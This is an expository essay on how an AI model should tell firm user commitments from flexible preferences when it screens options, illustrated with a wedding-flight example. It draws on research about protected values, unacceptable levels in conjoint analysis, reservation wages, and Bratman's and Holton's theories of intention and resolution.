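# Firm Commitments and Flexible Preferences When an AI Assistant Screens Options

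## What does it mean to screen options, and what makes a constraint firm?

Screening is the stage of a choice at which someone discards options before comparing the ones that remain. An option is any item or course of action that a person could choose, such as a flight. People have long left some of this work to travel agents, and they now leave much of it to AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models that take a request in ordinary language, search for the user, and return a short list or a finished booking. The user rarely sees what the assistant discarded, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how the assistant interprets the conditions in the request. People tend to state firm and flexible conditions in much the same words.

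Suppose a user needs a flight to a sister's wedding. It should arrive by 18:00 on Friday, in time for the rehearsal, and cost at most $500. It should not be with Airline X ("I've given them up"), and ideally it would be nonstop. The search finds four flights.

| Option | Price | Stops | Arrival | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $480 | one | Friday, on time | not X |
| B | $530 | none | Friday, on time | not X |
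| C | $300 | none | Saturday | not X |
| D | $350 | none | Friday, on time | X |

Strict screening on arrival, price and airline leaves only A. B costs $30 too much, C lands a day late, and D is with the wrong airline. (If the assistant had also applied the nonstop preference strictly, it would have eliminated A too, making the request infeasible, which means that no available option meets all the constraints.) The user therefore changes planes on a $480 trip and never learns that a nonstop flight was available for $50 more. Whether that is good service depends on information that isn't in the table.

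An option must meet a hard constraint to stay in consideration. Violating a soft constraint makes an option worse but doesn't rule it out. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a planning tool that lets users label their own constraints, gives the example of cooking for someone with a gluten sensitivity, where avoiding gluten is a strict rule and the choice between spaghetti, linguine and penne is a preference. How much a soft constraint matters depends on the user's trade-off rate, which is how much of one good they would accept in exchange for losing some of another. In the table, A and B differ by $50 and one stop, so a user who would pay more than $50 to avoid changing planes would prefer B, provided the $500 cap is flexible.

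If it does, hiding B is over-filtering, because the assistant has hidden an option the user would have been glad to see and choose. Under-filtering is the opposite mistake of showing or choosing an option the user had good reason to want excluded, such as booking B for someone who has exactly $500. Loosening every condition enough to admit B does not solve the problem, because that may also admit C and D.

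### Strengths that offset weaknesses

Psychologists divide models of choice according to whether a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. In compensatory choice it can. *Beyond the Surface*, a review of theories of decision-making, illustrates this with a choice between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $200, where the larger payoff makes up for the lower probability. If the wedding traveller chose in a purely compensatory way, C would still be in the running. It is nonstop and $180 cheaper than A, and a large enough saving would eventually make up for missing the rehearsal. (Some systems express the same idea as a numerical penalty for each violated condition.)

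In non-compensatory choice, a lower price cannot make up for losing on a feature considered earlier. The lexicographic version compares options on one feature at a time, in order of importance, and stops when only one option is left. If the traveller ranks arrival first and airline second, C is eliminated and then D. A then wins at $480 if price is third, while B wins if nonstop is third. Elimination by aspects, a related model, removes options that have some unwanted feature, one feature at a time, until a single option remains.

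Many people probably both screen and weigh options. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* fitted two models to data from a commercial survey of consumer choices. One used only elimination by aspects. In the other, which performed better, respondents first screened out options with certain features and then weighed all the features of the rest. A sample flight request in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), which uses language models to pick from large sets of options, also combines the two. Each ticket "must not exceed $400", nonstop flights are "highly preferred", and secondary preferences break ties among flights that pass. Under those instructions, a nonstop flight at $401 loses to any flight that qualifies. Consumer research has more often assumed weighing throughout. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann,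 Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) used an online study to compare that approach's predictions with those of a lexicographic one.

Neither kind of choice is a reliable guide to how firm a constraint is. The two can produce identical behaviour. If three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the scores are added, the process is compensatory in form, but the last two features add up to only 3 and can never outweigh the first. A person may also screen strictly just to shorten the search. Our traveller could have typed "at most $500" because the site had a box for a maximum price.

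### Where firmness comes from

Some constraints are firm because of facts about health, law or feasibility. Examples include a severe allergy and a bank card with $500 left on it. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on supplying AI systems with the rules of a particular field, gives a statutory privacy requirement as an example of a hard constraint. The user did not choose these constraints and cannot waive them, but may be wrong about the facts.

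A promise to another person is firm because that person has a claim to it. If the traveller told their sister "I'll be there on Friday", the 18:00 deadline is partly hers. She can release the traveller from it with a text message, but a lower fare doesn't remove it. An assistant that suggests C to save $180 is in effect suggesting that the user break a promise, or at least renegotiate it.

"I've given them up" reports a decision the user has already made. Nobody else has a claim on that decision, so the user can revoke it without asking anyone, which makes it less obvious why it should bind at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that decisions, promises, orders and certain rules share a feature that ordinary reasons lack. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes his view that we need the notion of an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons,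 to understand any of them. If Raz is right, the decision against Airline X bears on the choice differently from a dislike of Airline X, which would be one more point against D.

Other constraints are values that the user refuses to trade, which psychologists call sacred values. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of moral values in Italian political groups, defines them as values that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparisons and exchanges. They need not be religious, and the study's examples include human life, rights and health. People typically resist trading such values for material benefits (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012, *The price of your soul*), so a bigger discount does not strengthen the case for an option that violates one.

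The wording of a request seldom shows which of these sources is behind it. The traveller's $500 could be a bank balance, a promise to a spouse, a budget fixed in January or a round number. Designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test AI systems, have had to choose a convention. *Trip+* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, treats a budget as a hard constraint if the user states a cap, but not if the traveller's profile gives a budget range. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests how assistants handle preferences that change during a conversation. One of its sample travellers asks for a hotel under $300 a night but will accept one under $400 if that proves impossible. The same traveller wants only direct flights, with no fallback, and rules out three airlines. A stated cap is therefore firm in *Trip+* but can have a fallback in *AcCoRD*. Either convention is reasonable for scoring a test,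 but an assistant that applied just one of them to every user would misread many people.

### Two questions inside "hard or soft"

People who call a constraint hard usually mean both that the user would not trade it away, no matter what they got in return, and that it is not open for discussion now. These two claims are independent, and all four combinations of true and false occur.

| | Not open for discussion now | Open for discussion now |
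|---|---|---|
| **Would not trade at any rate** | a severe allergy | a moral scruple the user has not settled |
| **Would trade at some rate** | the renounced airline | the wish for a nonstop flight |

The allergy and the nonstop wish are clear examples of a hard and a soft constraint, respectively. The wish is a defeasible preference, which the user would give up for a sufficiently better option, and an assistant can raise it freely.

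For the scruple, imagine that the traveller has read reports of an airline mistreating its cabin crew. The traveller thinks that if the reports are true, flying with that airline would be wrong at any price. But they have not decided whether the reports are true or whether a passenger shares the blame. They would welcome better evidence about the reports, while a $100 discount would be irrelevant. An assistant that mistook their uncertainty for willingness to negotiate would offer the discount.

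The airline is the most important case for screening. Suppose the traveller gave up Airline X after years of delays and lost bags. No sacred value is at stake, and if the traveller were deciding from scratch, some fare would surely be low enough, perhaps even D's $350. But the traveller has already decided, and so doesn't have to reconsider the airline every time a cheap fare appears. The term "firm commitment" therefore covers both a constraint that the user will not trade away and one that the user has settled and does not want reopened without special reason.

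A settled matter of this kind can still be revised, and *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero, 2010) explains how. On this account, a decision normally supplies a second-order reason to ignore the balance of first-order reasons (here price, comfort and timetable) and act as decided. The excluded considerations cannot override the decision because they are not weighed at all. But a person may set the decision aside if they suspect that they misremember it, or that it was mistaken or unjustified when they made it. Ferrero adds that a rational agent should be ready to reopen a settled matter when reasonable doubt arises. This sort of stability is also important in Michael Bratman's theory of intention, on which Ferrero draws. In the example, discovering that a different carrier had lost the bags would be an argument against the decision, but D's low fare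 is not.

Deciding to exclude an option differs from putting a very heavy weight against it. Strong enough reasons on the other side will outweigh any finite weight, so every new fare requires a fresh comparison. An exclusion doesn't change as the discount grows, though a small piece of news about the reasons for it can overturn it. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since a $1 fare might make anyone wonder whether the rule still made sense, but it holds up well for ordinary fares.

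An assistant can still mention a constraint that is not up for weighing. *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons* (Hatzistavrou, 2012) treats unwillingness to reconsider as a default position rather than an unwavering commitment. Reconsideration means reopening a settled decision, whether or not one ends up keeping it, and for Hatzistavrou it requires a willingness to change one's mind about the reasons behind the decision. Several related activities do not count as reconsideration, such as making an exception to a rule or working out what it covers. A diplomat with a rule against smoking makes an exception when he accepts a dictator's cigar to avoid endangering talks on releasing prisoners, but he keeps the rule. On holiday, he checks whether the substance in a local water pipe is harmful to work out whether the rule applies to it. Similarly, if another airline sold a ticket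 for a plane that Airline X operates, an assistant could ask the wedding traveller whether the constraint covers that flight without reopening the decision behind it.

The usual vocabulary doesn't clearly separate these things. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, a constraint is soft if it admits exceptions, leaves discretion over how to satisfy it, or has to be balanced against other considerations. The traveller's rule about Airline X surely admits exceptions, such as taking the last seat out before a funeral, so it counts as soft. An assistant that balances soft constraints against price will then break the rule because D is $130 cheaper than A. *COMPASS* (2025), another travel benchmark, describes hard constraints as non-negotiable and turns soft preferences into a quantity to maximise, which leaves no place for a constraint that the user might one day drop but does not want to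 trade off today.

The "now" in the second question matters too, because a constraint can change places in the table while someone is planning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, and found that both constraints and preferences emerged and shifted as people explored what was available. The travel agents probed for what clients had left unsaid and helped them work through conflicts. The AI tools that the travellers tried, the summer 2024 versions of Gemini and Tripadvisor, mostly responded to stated needs. The study is small and the tools are now old, but its findings about how people plan depend less on the tools.

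Finer grades of strictness would not fix this. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) sorts preferences into must, prefer, avoid and reject, and one of its sample travellers avoids trains and rejects Hunan cuisine. An allergy and an airline the user has ruled out in irritation would both go under "reject". Numbers allow finer distinctions, but Lee and colleagues point to earlier findings that users struggle to know which value to pick or how strictly the system will enforce it. Even a well-chosen number records only how much a constraint matters to the user, not whether the user is willing to discuss it today.

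## Do people keep to the limits they call absolute?

Market researchers have a practical reason to check whether people keep to the limits they call absolute, because some of their surveys rely on those limits. In conjoint analysis, a survey method, respondents rate or choose among product profiles, such as a laptop with a 15-inch screen, 2 GB of memory and a price of $1,300. The researcher uses the answers to estimate how much each feature adds to or takes away from a product's appeal. Covering ten features takes many questions, so some commercial versions start by asking which features are "completely unacceptable" and drop every product that has one, much as an assistant might drop every flight over $500.

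Early tests of this shortcut gave conflicting results. In a 1988 study, Srinivasan asked MBA students which job features would make them reject an offer whatever its other merits. When the students chose real jobs several months later, none of the 54 accepted one with a feature they had ruled out. Bucklin and Srinivasan (1991) similarly found that coffee brands people had called totally unacceptable made up less than 1% of the volume. But Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988) found that a significant share of respondents did not eliminate products with "unacceptable" features, and instead treated such a feature as a serious drawback that other features could make up for. Klein had found the same in 1986.

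The wording may explain part of the difference, since Srinivasan's question stated that nothing else about the job could compensate. The choices also differed. A student with a good offer that meets all their conditions has no reason to break one, so we would expect the perfect record of those 54 students whether their limits were absolute or merely strong. Survey designers deliberately mix good and bad features, so a product that breaks a limit can still be attractive, and choosing it has no consequences for the respondent.

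In *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992) kept products with a feature the respondent had labelled unacceptable, but gave that feature a low value. The value was what the trade-off questions would have produced if the respondent had consistently treated the feature as unacceptable. In a computerised interview that adapts to earlier answers, this method predicted choices better than eliminating the products did. It also did as well as a model that ignored the labels and relied on trade-off questions alone, even though respondents had answered about 30% fewer of those questions.

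If the labels had marked hard constraints, elimination should have done at least as well as a low value. The labels were still informative, because they replaced almost a third of the questions at no cost in accuracy. They just seem to have meant "very bad" more often than "never". (The difference doesn't always show up. In the studies by Klein and by Green and colleagues, both treatments predicted about the same percentage of first choices, probably because a product with a very bad feature rarely comes first anyway.)

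Johnson and Orme (2007), in *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC*, also thought that people in earlier surveys were quick to mark features as unacceptable when they were probably just undesirable. In their own interview, they showed respondents some laptops first and offered them a cutoff rule only if their choices so far were consistent with it. Respondents still confirmed enough rules to remove an average of 8 laptops out of 40.

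### Values that people refuse to trade

A shopper loses little by exaggerating a dislike of small screens, but one might expect moral limits to be firmer. Psychologists also call the previous section's sacred values "protected values", and Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) describes them as absolute rules about actions, not consequences. Someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees. In economic terms, the person claims an infinite trade-off rate.

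Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven experiments to test whether people keep to limits they call absolute. In the first, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students, who said whether each was never acceptable, "no matter how great the benefits", or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They chose "never" 57% of the time, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would make the forbidden actions acceptable. They managed this for 53% of their "never" answers but withdrew only about 10% of those answers, so they usually kept calling an action never acceptable even after describing a case in which it would be acceptable.

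They may have meant something that neither of the two available answers expressed. The second experiment, an online questionnaire with 50 new participants, offered a longer list of answers. In 38% of cases, participants said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In about 28%, they called it unacceptable as a general rule but allowed exceptions "if we are sure enough". Few chose the more philosophical answers, such as the view that one can imagine benefits that would justify the action, but they never occur in real life (7%). A travel site with only a "must have" box would presumably record many rules as absolute even though its users would allow exceptions.

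The third experiment combined the longer list with a challenge. Participants thought of counterexamples for 34% of the challenged values. They stopped treating the value as absolute in 40% of the cases where they found a counterexample, compared with 5% where they did not. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, because participants changed some unchallenged answers to absolute.

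Experiment 4 had a better control. Its 63 participants answered questions about eight issues twice. In between, some tried to think of counterexamples for all eight issues, some for four and some for none. Among those who worked on four, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged issues but barely changed on the others, going from 46% to 47%. The challenge affected only the issues it covered, so people evidently didn't look for exceptions to their other rules unless asked.

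In 51 cases, participants who had given an absolute answer tried to think of a counterexample. They dropped the absolute answer in 17 cases, gave a counterexample but kept the answer in 16, and found no counterexample in 18. Most of the counterexamples involved sacrificing something to protect more of the same thing, such as sacrificing some species to save more species. Participants may have got this idea from earlier questions about such trades. The wedding traveller might make a similar exception and accept a Saturday arrival if a storm threatened to ground every Friday flight and make them miss the wedding itself. That would not mean they would miss the rehearsal to save $180.

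Protected values can also conflict with one another. In the fifth experiment, participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. They resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved other conflicts. In about two-thirds of the protected pairs, they did not think it would be immoral to cut either programme to spare the other. But they more often said that such choices could always be avoided (23% of cases, against 12% for unprotected values). People may find it easy to call several values absolute if they never expect to have to choose between them.

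### Small risks and small violations

Many people who say they would never trade a life for money will cross a road to collect a large cheque, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Baron and Leshner's sixth experiment tested this familiar objection to absolute limits. Forty-nine people took the role of a government official deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The benefits, harms and probabilities varied. Participants gave absolute answers, such as that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, in 11% of cases when one eater in a million would get a stomach ache and in 29% when one in a million would die.

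People who gave absolute answers still sometimes approved the wheat. The table shows how often participants approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of the harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

On the standard account of choice under risk, it is worth accepting a probability *p* of a violation if *pL* is less than *B*, where *L is the loss a person assigns to the violation* and *B* is the value of the benefit. If *L* is infinite, so is *pL*, however small *p* is, and no finite benefit is enough. Anyone who accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 chance must therefore have a finite *L*, which is inconsistent with an infinite trade-off rate.

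But the argument sets only a very high upper limit on *L*, ten million times *B*. A traveller who accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 risk of missing the rehearsal to save $180 has shown that missing it would cost them less than $1.8 billion. The loss is therefore not infinite, but this gives an assistant no reason to suggest option C, which would make them miss the rehearsal for certain.

Baron and Leshner point out that people may also round tiny probabilities down to zero. In their last experiment, they therefore varied the amount of harm as well, from one occurrence to 125, across ten issues such as the extinction of a species and the decay of a museum painting. An absolute rule should forbid one violation as firmly as 125. But the amount of harm affected participants' judgments about protected values, and they found no significant difference between the size of this effect for protected and unprotected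 values. When the risk of a single occurrence was 1 in 10,000,000, participants with protected values accepted the action more than half the time.

The order of the questions also mattered. For protected values, participants who rated specific risks first accepted 36% of them, while those who stated their limits first accepted 18%. Baron and Leshner suggest that the second group may have been trying to be consistent with the limits they had stated. If so, asking people for a limit can make them stricter for a while, and a form that begins by asking for a maximum price may have the same effect.

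The format of the question can even reverse the result. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out some others downstream. Half the students named the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open the dam. The other half said yes or no to a series of numbers from 2 to 18. In the first format, students who held more of the relevant values as protected accepted fewer losses (a correlation of −0.57). In the second, students with more protected values accepted more losses (0.38).

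Bartels and Medin think the formats direct attention differently. Asking for a single maximum makes people think about whether to cause any harm, while a series of numbers suggests that some trade-off is expected and focuses them on the net result. Someone who cares a lot about fish could easily be the strictest respondent in one format and the most focused on the net result in the other. Bartels and Medin compare this to an heirloom owner who is reluctant to sell at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price possible out of the same respect for the heirloom. The study was small, and in the dilemma about famine relief the difference was not statistically reliable in either format. Still, it is hard to treat a student's answer in either format as a measure of how firmly they hold the value.

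### Cutoffs in what people do

All of this evidence starts with limits that people state, but Bruch, Feinberg and Lee (2016) looked for limits in people's behaviour. Their dating-site data covered 1.1 million decisions by 1,855 users in the New York and New Jersey area about whose profile to view and whom to write to (Global Dating Insights, *Study Proves That Many Cliches About Men, Women & Online Dating Are True*). According to the University of Michigan's *First date?* (2017), users quickly screened out obvious mismatches, then considered the rest more carefully. Deal-breakers tended to come early, and a wider range of attributes mattered later.

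The University of Michigan reports that a profile without a photo was a no-go, age was a major deal-breaker, and smokers' profiles got about a tenth as many clicks. This supports the view that people do screen on a site where the choices affect their lives. But smokers' profiles still got some clicks. Perhaps nine users in ten never click on smokers and the tenth doesn't care, or perhaps almost everyone makes an occasional exception for an otherwise wonderful profile. The average fits either explanation.

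People whose choices fit a cutoff may not have used one. Johnson and Orme looked at a survey with 18 choices per person and found that they could account for all the choices of 80% of respondents by assuming that each attended to at most three feature levels. But two of the 37 levels were also enough to explain all the choices of a simulated respondent that weighed every feature. In experiments on choosing a partner, Conroy-Beam (2018) and Brandner and colleagues (2020) found that models in which strengths offset weaknesses described the choices better than models with strict cutoffs.

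A real cutoff is not necessarily a commitment. On the Michigan account, users screen to make the process less overwhelming. Nobody can read every profile on a large site, so it makes sense to skip a group in which good matches are rare, even if it contains a few. Someone who skips smokers for this reason would be pleased if a friend said, "I know he smokes, but you really should meet him." The same suggestion would not please someone who has promised themselves never to live with a smoker again, though both people's clicks could have been identical up to that point.

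The difference matters for an assistant because it can read every profile or fare with almost no effort from the user. A cutoff that exists only to save effort is much less useful when the assistant does the searching. If the wedding traveller usually ticks "nonstop only" because the full list of flights is too long to read, an assistant that applies the habit strictly will eliminate A without saving the traveller any work.

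Cutoffs may also depend on what happens if nothing passes them. Wongsomboon and Gesselman studied how the prospect of being single for a long time, and the stigma attached to it, can lower dating standards. According to PsyPost's summary of their work, *Singlehood stigma and the fear of being alone linked to more flexible dating standards*, people judge a potential partner partly against the alternative of being alone. Standards that change with the alternatives are not absolute, though they may be quite stable while the alternatives stay the same.

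### Minimum wages and accepted offers

Job searches allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask people for a limit and then see which real offers they accept. A person's reservation wage is the lowest wage at which they would take a job. Krueger and Mueller (2014), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Reservation Wages*, surveyed 6,025 people receiving unemployment benefits in New Jersey every week for up to 24 weeks. They compared each job offer with the reservation wage from an earlier interview, so that people could not adjust the limit to fit a decision they had already made.

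Job seekers accepted 74.1% of the offers that met their stated minimum and 50.5% of the offers below it. For full-time jobs alone, the figures were 73.8% and 44.4%. People may have broken their limits more often than these figures show, because about a quarter of those with an offer below their minimum were still undecided when interviewed. Among undecided people with full-time offers, 26% had stopped receiving benefits within a month, compared with 46% of those who had said yes and 5% of those who had said no, so some of them probably took the job.

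An assistant that hid every job below the stated minimum would therefore have hidden many jobs that people went on to take. Still, the chance of acceptance jumped at the stated minimum, and the minimum predicted acceptance better than the person's previous wage did. But accepted wages were on average about 2% below the minimum, so the minimum looks more like a typical accepted wage than a floor.

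Some of the apparent violations are probably data errors, since Krueger and Mueller had to convert weekly and annual pay into hourly wages using imprecise reports of hours. Job seekers may not have seen others as violations. When someone says "at least $20 an hour", they probably have in mind a job with an ordinary commute and ordinary benefits. They might take $19 for a job around the corner and refuse $21 for one two bus rides away. People who rejected offers above their minimum mentioned unsuitable working conditions (28%) and transport problems (19%), although there were only 42 such rejections. Krueger also found in earlier work that many people looking for full-time work would accept a part-time job below their reservation wage. The traveller's $500 cap may rest on a similar unstated assumption. If they were picturing a one-stop flight when they typed it, they hadn't considered a case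 like B at $530, so choosing B would not be a clear violation.

In economic models of job search, the reservation wage is the wage at which a person would be equally happy to take the job or keep looking. It isn't a commitment, so it should fall as unemployment benefits run out. The limits in New Jersey fell by only 0.05% to 0.14% a week, less than such a model predicted, so people often took jobs below their minimum without first lowering it much. People who had been unemployed for about a year and a half or longer were more likely both to accept offers below their minimum and to reject offers above it. Krueger and Mueller conclude that for this group, the stated figure had become a noisier signal but was not necessarily too high.

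Davis and Krolikowski (2024), in *Reservation Wages Revisited*, found a faster decline of about 0.3% a week in Illinois, where benefits lasted 26 weeks instead of New Jersey's 99. At that rate, a minimum of $20 an hour falls to about $18.50 after six months. At the start, the job seekers predicted on average that their minimum would fall by 0.3% to 0.4% a week if they stayed unemployed. So someone can sincerely refuse $19 an hour today while expecting to accept it in six months if still unemployed. The initial minimum still helped predict pay months later. Among about 400 people who found work, an initial minimum that was 1% higher went with a new wage that was 0.78% higher.

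### Giving way and changing one's mind

The studies tested only some kinds of limit, so they don't show that limits are mostly bluster or that an assistant should treat every limit as open to trade-offs. They have no bearing on limits set by an allergy or a bank balance, or on the traveller's obligation to the sister to be there on Friday.

People who made exceptions often did so only for a large benefit. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but add that a value may remain strong after its holder admits an exception, in that only a very large benefit would justify one. Someone who would cut down an old forest for a cancer cure has not agreed to do it for a car park. Similarly, a traveller who would fly with Airline X to reach a dying parent has not told an assistant whether to show D.

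Participants in the experiments also looked for exceptions because researchers had paid them to take part and then told them to look. When nobody told them to, as with the unchallenged issues in Experiment 4, their limits barely changed. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against treating a settled decision as firm. A traveller who has ruled out Airline X can stick to that decision even while admitting that they would fly for $50. An assistant that showed fares because of that admission would be pushing the traveller to reconsider, as the interviewer pushed the students.

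Baron and Leshner reject the inference that people who violate a value don't really hold it. They assume that people sometimes violate their protected values, and they note that someone who learns of a violation may regret the action instead of revising the value. They treat guilt on confronting the inconsistency as a sign that the value was real, but not as proof, because they think some guilt would disappear if the person reflected on whether the rule had been too sweeping. A record of purchases can't settle the question because it doesn't show what the person would judge after reflection.

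Two travellers who have both renounced Airline X might both buy D for $350 when an assistant shows it to them. The first has a pleasant flight and realises that the rule had outlived its purpose. The second spends the flight annoyed at having fallen for a cheap fare again, and still thinks the rule was right. Their booking records are identical, so an assistant that learned from those records would start showing Airline X to both. The second traveller would have reason to object, since people make such rules partly to avoid temptation and regret.

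## Why should a settled decision resist a better option?

Option D is nonstop, on time and $130 cheaper than A, so the traveller who has given up Airline X misses a better flight by sticking to that decision. One reason to stick to it is to avoid temptation. Philosophers have also argued that people have too little time and attention to rethink everything, and that they need to be able to rely on their own and other people's plans. These reasons don't all apply equally when a machine does the searching.

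### How plans narrow a choice

Michael Bratman starts his theory of intention by asking why people decide things in advance when they could wait and do whatever seems best at the time. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two answers. Thinking takes time, so someone who left every choice to the last minute would often have to act without much thought. People also need to coordinate with one another and coordinate their own actions over time. An intention about the future helps with both because it settles a question early.

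A settled decision shapes later thinking. Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The plan requires him to find a way from his hotel to the airport, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. In planning theory, the process that ruled out the limousine is called a compatibility filter. It removed the limousine before he considered the price, even though the limousine may have been the best value of the three.

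Plans can only do this if they are fairly stable. If the wedding traveller reconsidered the choice of flight every evening, nobody could arrange a lift from the airport. Bratman therefore treats not reconsidering as the default, even after some kinds of news. People have to rethink a plan when they learn it has become impossible, but normally don't when they learn of another point in its favour. Other news falls in between. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hear on the way about a string quartet playing nearby.

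Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best given what one now knows. On that view, the theatregoer has no reason to stick to the plan once the facts turn out differently. Bratman disagrees because rethinking a plan can mean undoing other arrangements. The theatregoer may have booked dinner next door and told a friend where to meet, and would have to change both to hear the quartet. It can therefore be reasonable to go to the theatre even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the quartet.

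People can't calculate each time whether reconsidering a decision would be worthwhile, because the calculation would use up much of the time it was supposed to save. They rely on habits instead, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run consequences. If a habit of ignoring small surprises serves someone well enough over the years, it is reasonable for them to ignore a particular small surprise.

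Sticking to a decision saves the effort of rethinking it, but the need to coordinate gives people a reason to be even steadier. People will go further out of their way to have lunch with a friend who rarely cancels than with one who is always open to a better offer. People also need to be able to rely on themselves. The early sacrifices of writing a book only make sense if the writer can trust themselves not to drop it at the first excuse.

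### The charge of rule worship

The standard objection to this kind of theory comes from J. J. C. Smart, who raised it against rule utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians judge acts by whether they follow rules that are themselves judged by their consequences. Suppose a rule of keeping promises does the most good overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it. The rule utilitarian still says to keep it. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", because good consequences were the only reason for having the rule, and in this case breaking it would have better consequences.

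The traveller faces the same objection if their only reason for avoiding Airline X was to save trouble in the long run. If they knew that the airline had run on time on this route for a year, and they were taking only hand luggage, keeping the rule would cost them $130 and add a change of planes without preventing any trouble.

Bratman accepts that people should not stick to a plan in a case like this, and he restricts his theory accordingly. The long-run value of a habit can make it reasonable not to reconsider, but only when habit determines whether the person reconsiders. If it is obvious to someone that changing course would be better, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, they have to reconsider. The traveller who knows the airline's record should therefore reconsider D, but a traveller who skipped D out of habit and never learned about the record was also reasonable.

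Bratman makes an exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgment, such as a traveller who has talked themselves into flying with Airline X four times, each time sure that this flight would be different. He mentions the exception only briefly, but it covers many of the decisions that people most want to protect.

Edward McClennen thought that plans should bind more tightly than this. He discussed a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill but do no lasting harm. A machine checks whether they have the intention and would carry it out. If so, they receive the money in the morning, before they have to drink. By the afternoon they have nothing to gain from drinking, but if they can foresee that they won't drink, they can't pass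 the test. McClennen recommended being a "resolute chooser", who forms the intention, gets the money and drinks. Bratman thinks it would be silly to drink after receiving the money.

Bratman took McClennen to mean that people should follow any policy with good long-run results, even when breaking it is obviously better. DeHelian and McClennen rejected that reading in a reply. They argued that a plan governs a later choice if the person can defend it both when making it and when carrying it out. Following the plan is then not rule worship, because the later self benefits too.

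The wedding trip illustrates this. In January, the traveller can either wait for the summer fares and trust themselves to avoid Airline X, or immediately buy a $600 ticket with another airline so that they can't give in later. They decide to wait, and in June they would rather buy D for $350 than A for $480, but would rather buy A than have the $600 ticket. If they had expected to give in, they would have bought that ticket in January. So even by their June preferences, they are better off keeping the rule than they would have been if they couldn't keep rules.

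Bratman could reply that the $600 ticket is no longer a possibility in June, when the choice is between A and D and the traveller prefers D. The dispute is about whether people should compare only the options still open to them or also consider what they gained by being someone who keeps such plans. McClennen's argument is strongest where the earlier self can predict the later one, as the machine does in the toxin puzzle. But people predict themselves badly, and a traveller who wrongly expected to keep the rule would have waited in January, bought D in June and paid the least.

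Bratman later concluded that practical benefits could not fully explain why someone should keep a plan on a particular occasion. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he adds that the norms of planning, including stability, are tied to governing one's own life over time. Millgram, reviewing Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), doubts that most people care enough about governing themselves for this explanation to work. Many take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims. A battalion commander acting on orders also has to plan coherently, even though someone else is in charge.

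### When reopening the question is the mistake

Richard Holton has written mainly about decisions people make because they expect to be tempted. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary desires the person fears having later. Someone who decides in the morning to work that evening, knowing that other things will appeal more by then, has made a resolution. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* points out that it would be silly to use the word for a decision to make pizza instead of pasta.

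Philosophers have usually defined weakness of will as acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Holton defines it as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to overcome. In this sense, a man who keeps vowing to stop eating meat and keeps giving in to steak is weak-willed, but a man who thinks he should stop and has never intended to is merely inconsistent. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton later became less sure that this matches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Persisting can also be a fault. Someone who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be merely stubborn to carry on.

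Resolutions raise a puzzle because temptation affects people's judgment as well as their desires. Holton's summary of his paper *Rational Resolve* (2004) cites evidence that tempted people revise their beliefs, and not necessarily irrationally. By evening, someone who resolved to work may sincerely think a night off would do them good. If they work anyway, they seem to be acting against their own judgment.

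To solve this problem, Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. It would be irrational to reconsider, conclude that giving in was best, and then refuse to give in. But someone who never reconsiders hasn't reached that conclusion, so they aren't acting against it. Holton compares them to people living under a god who punishes every correct long division. These people could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or avoid long division.

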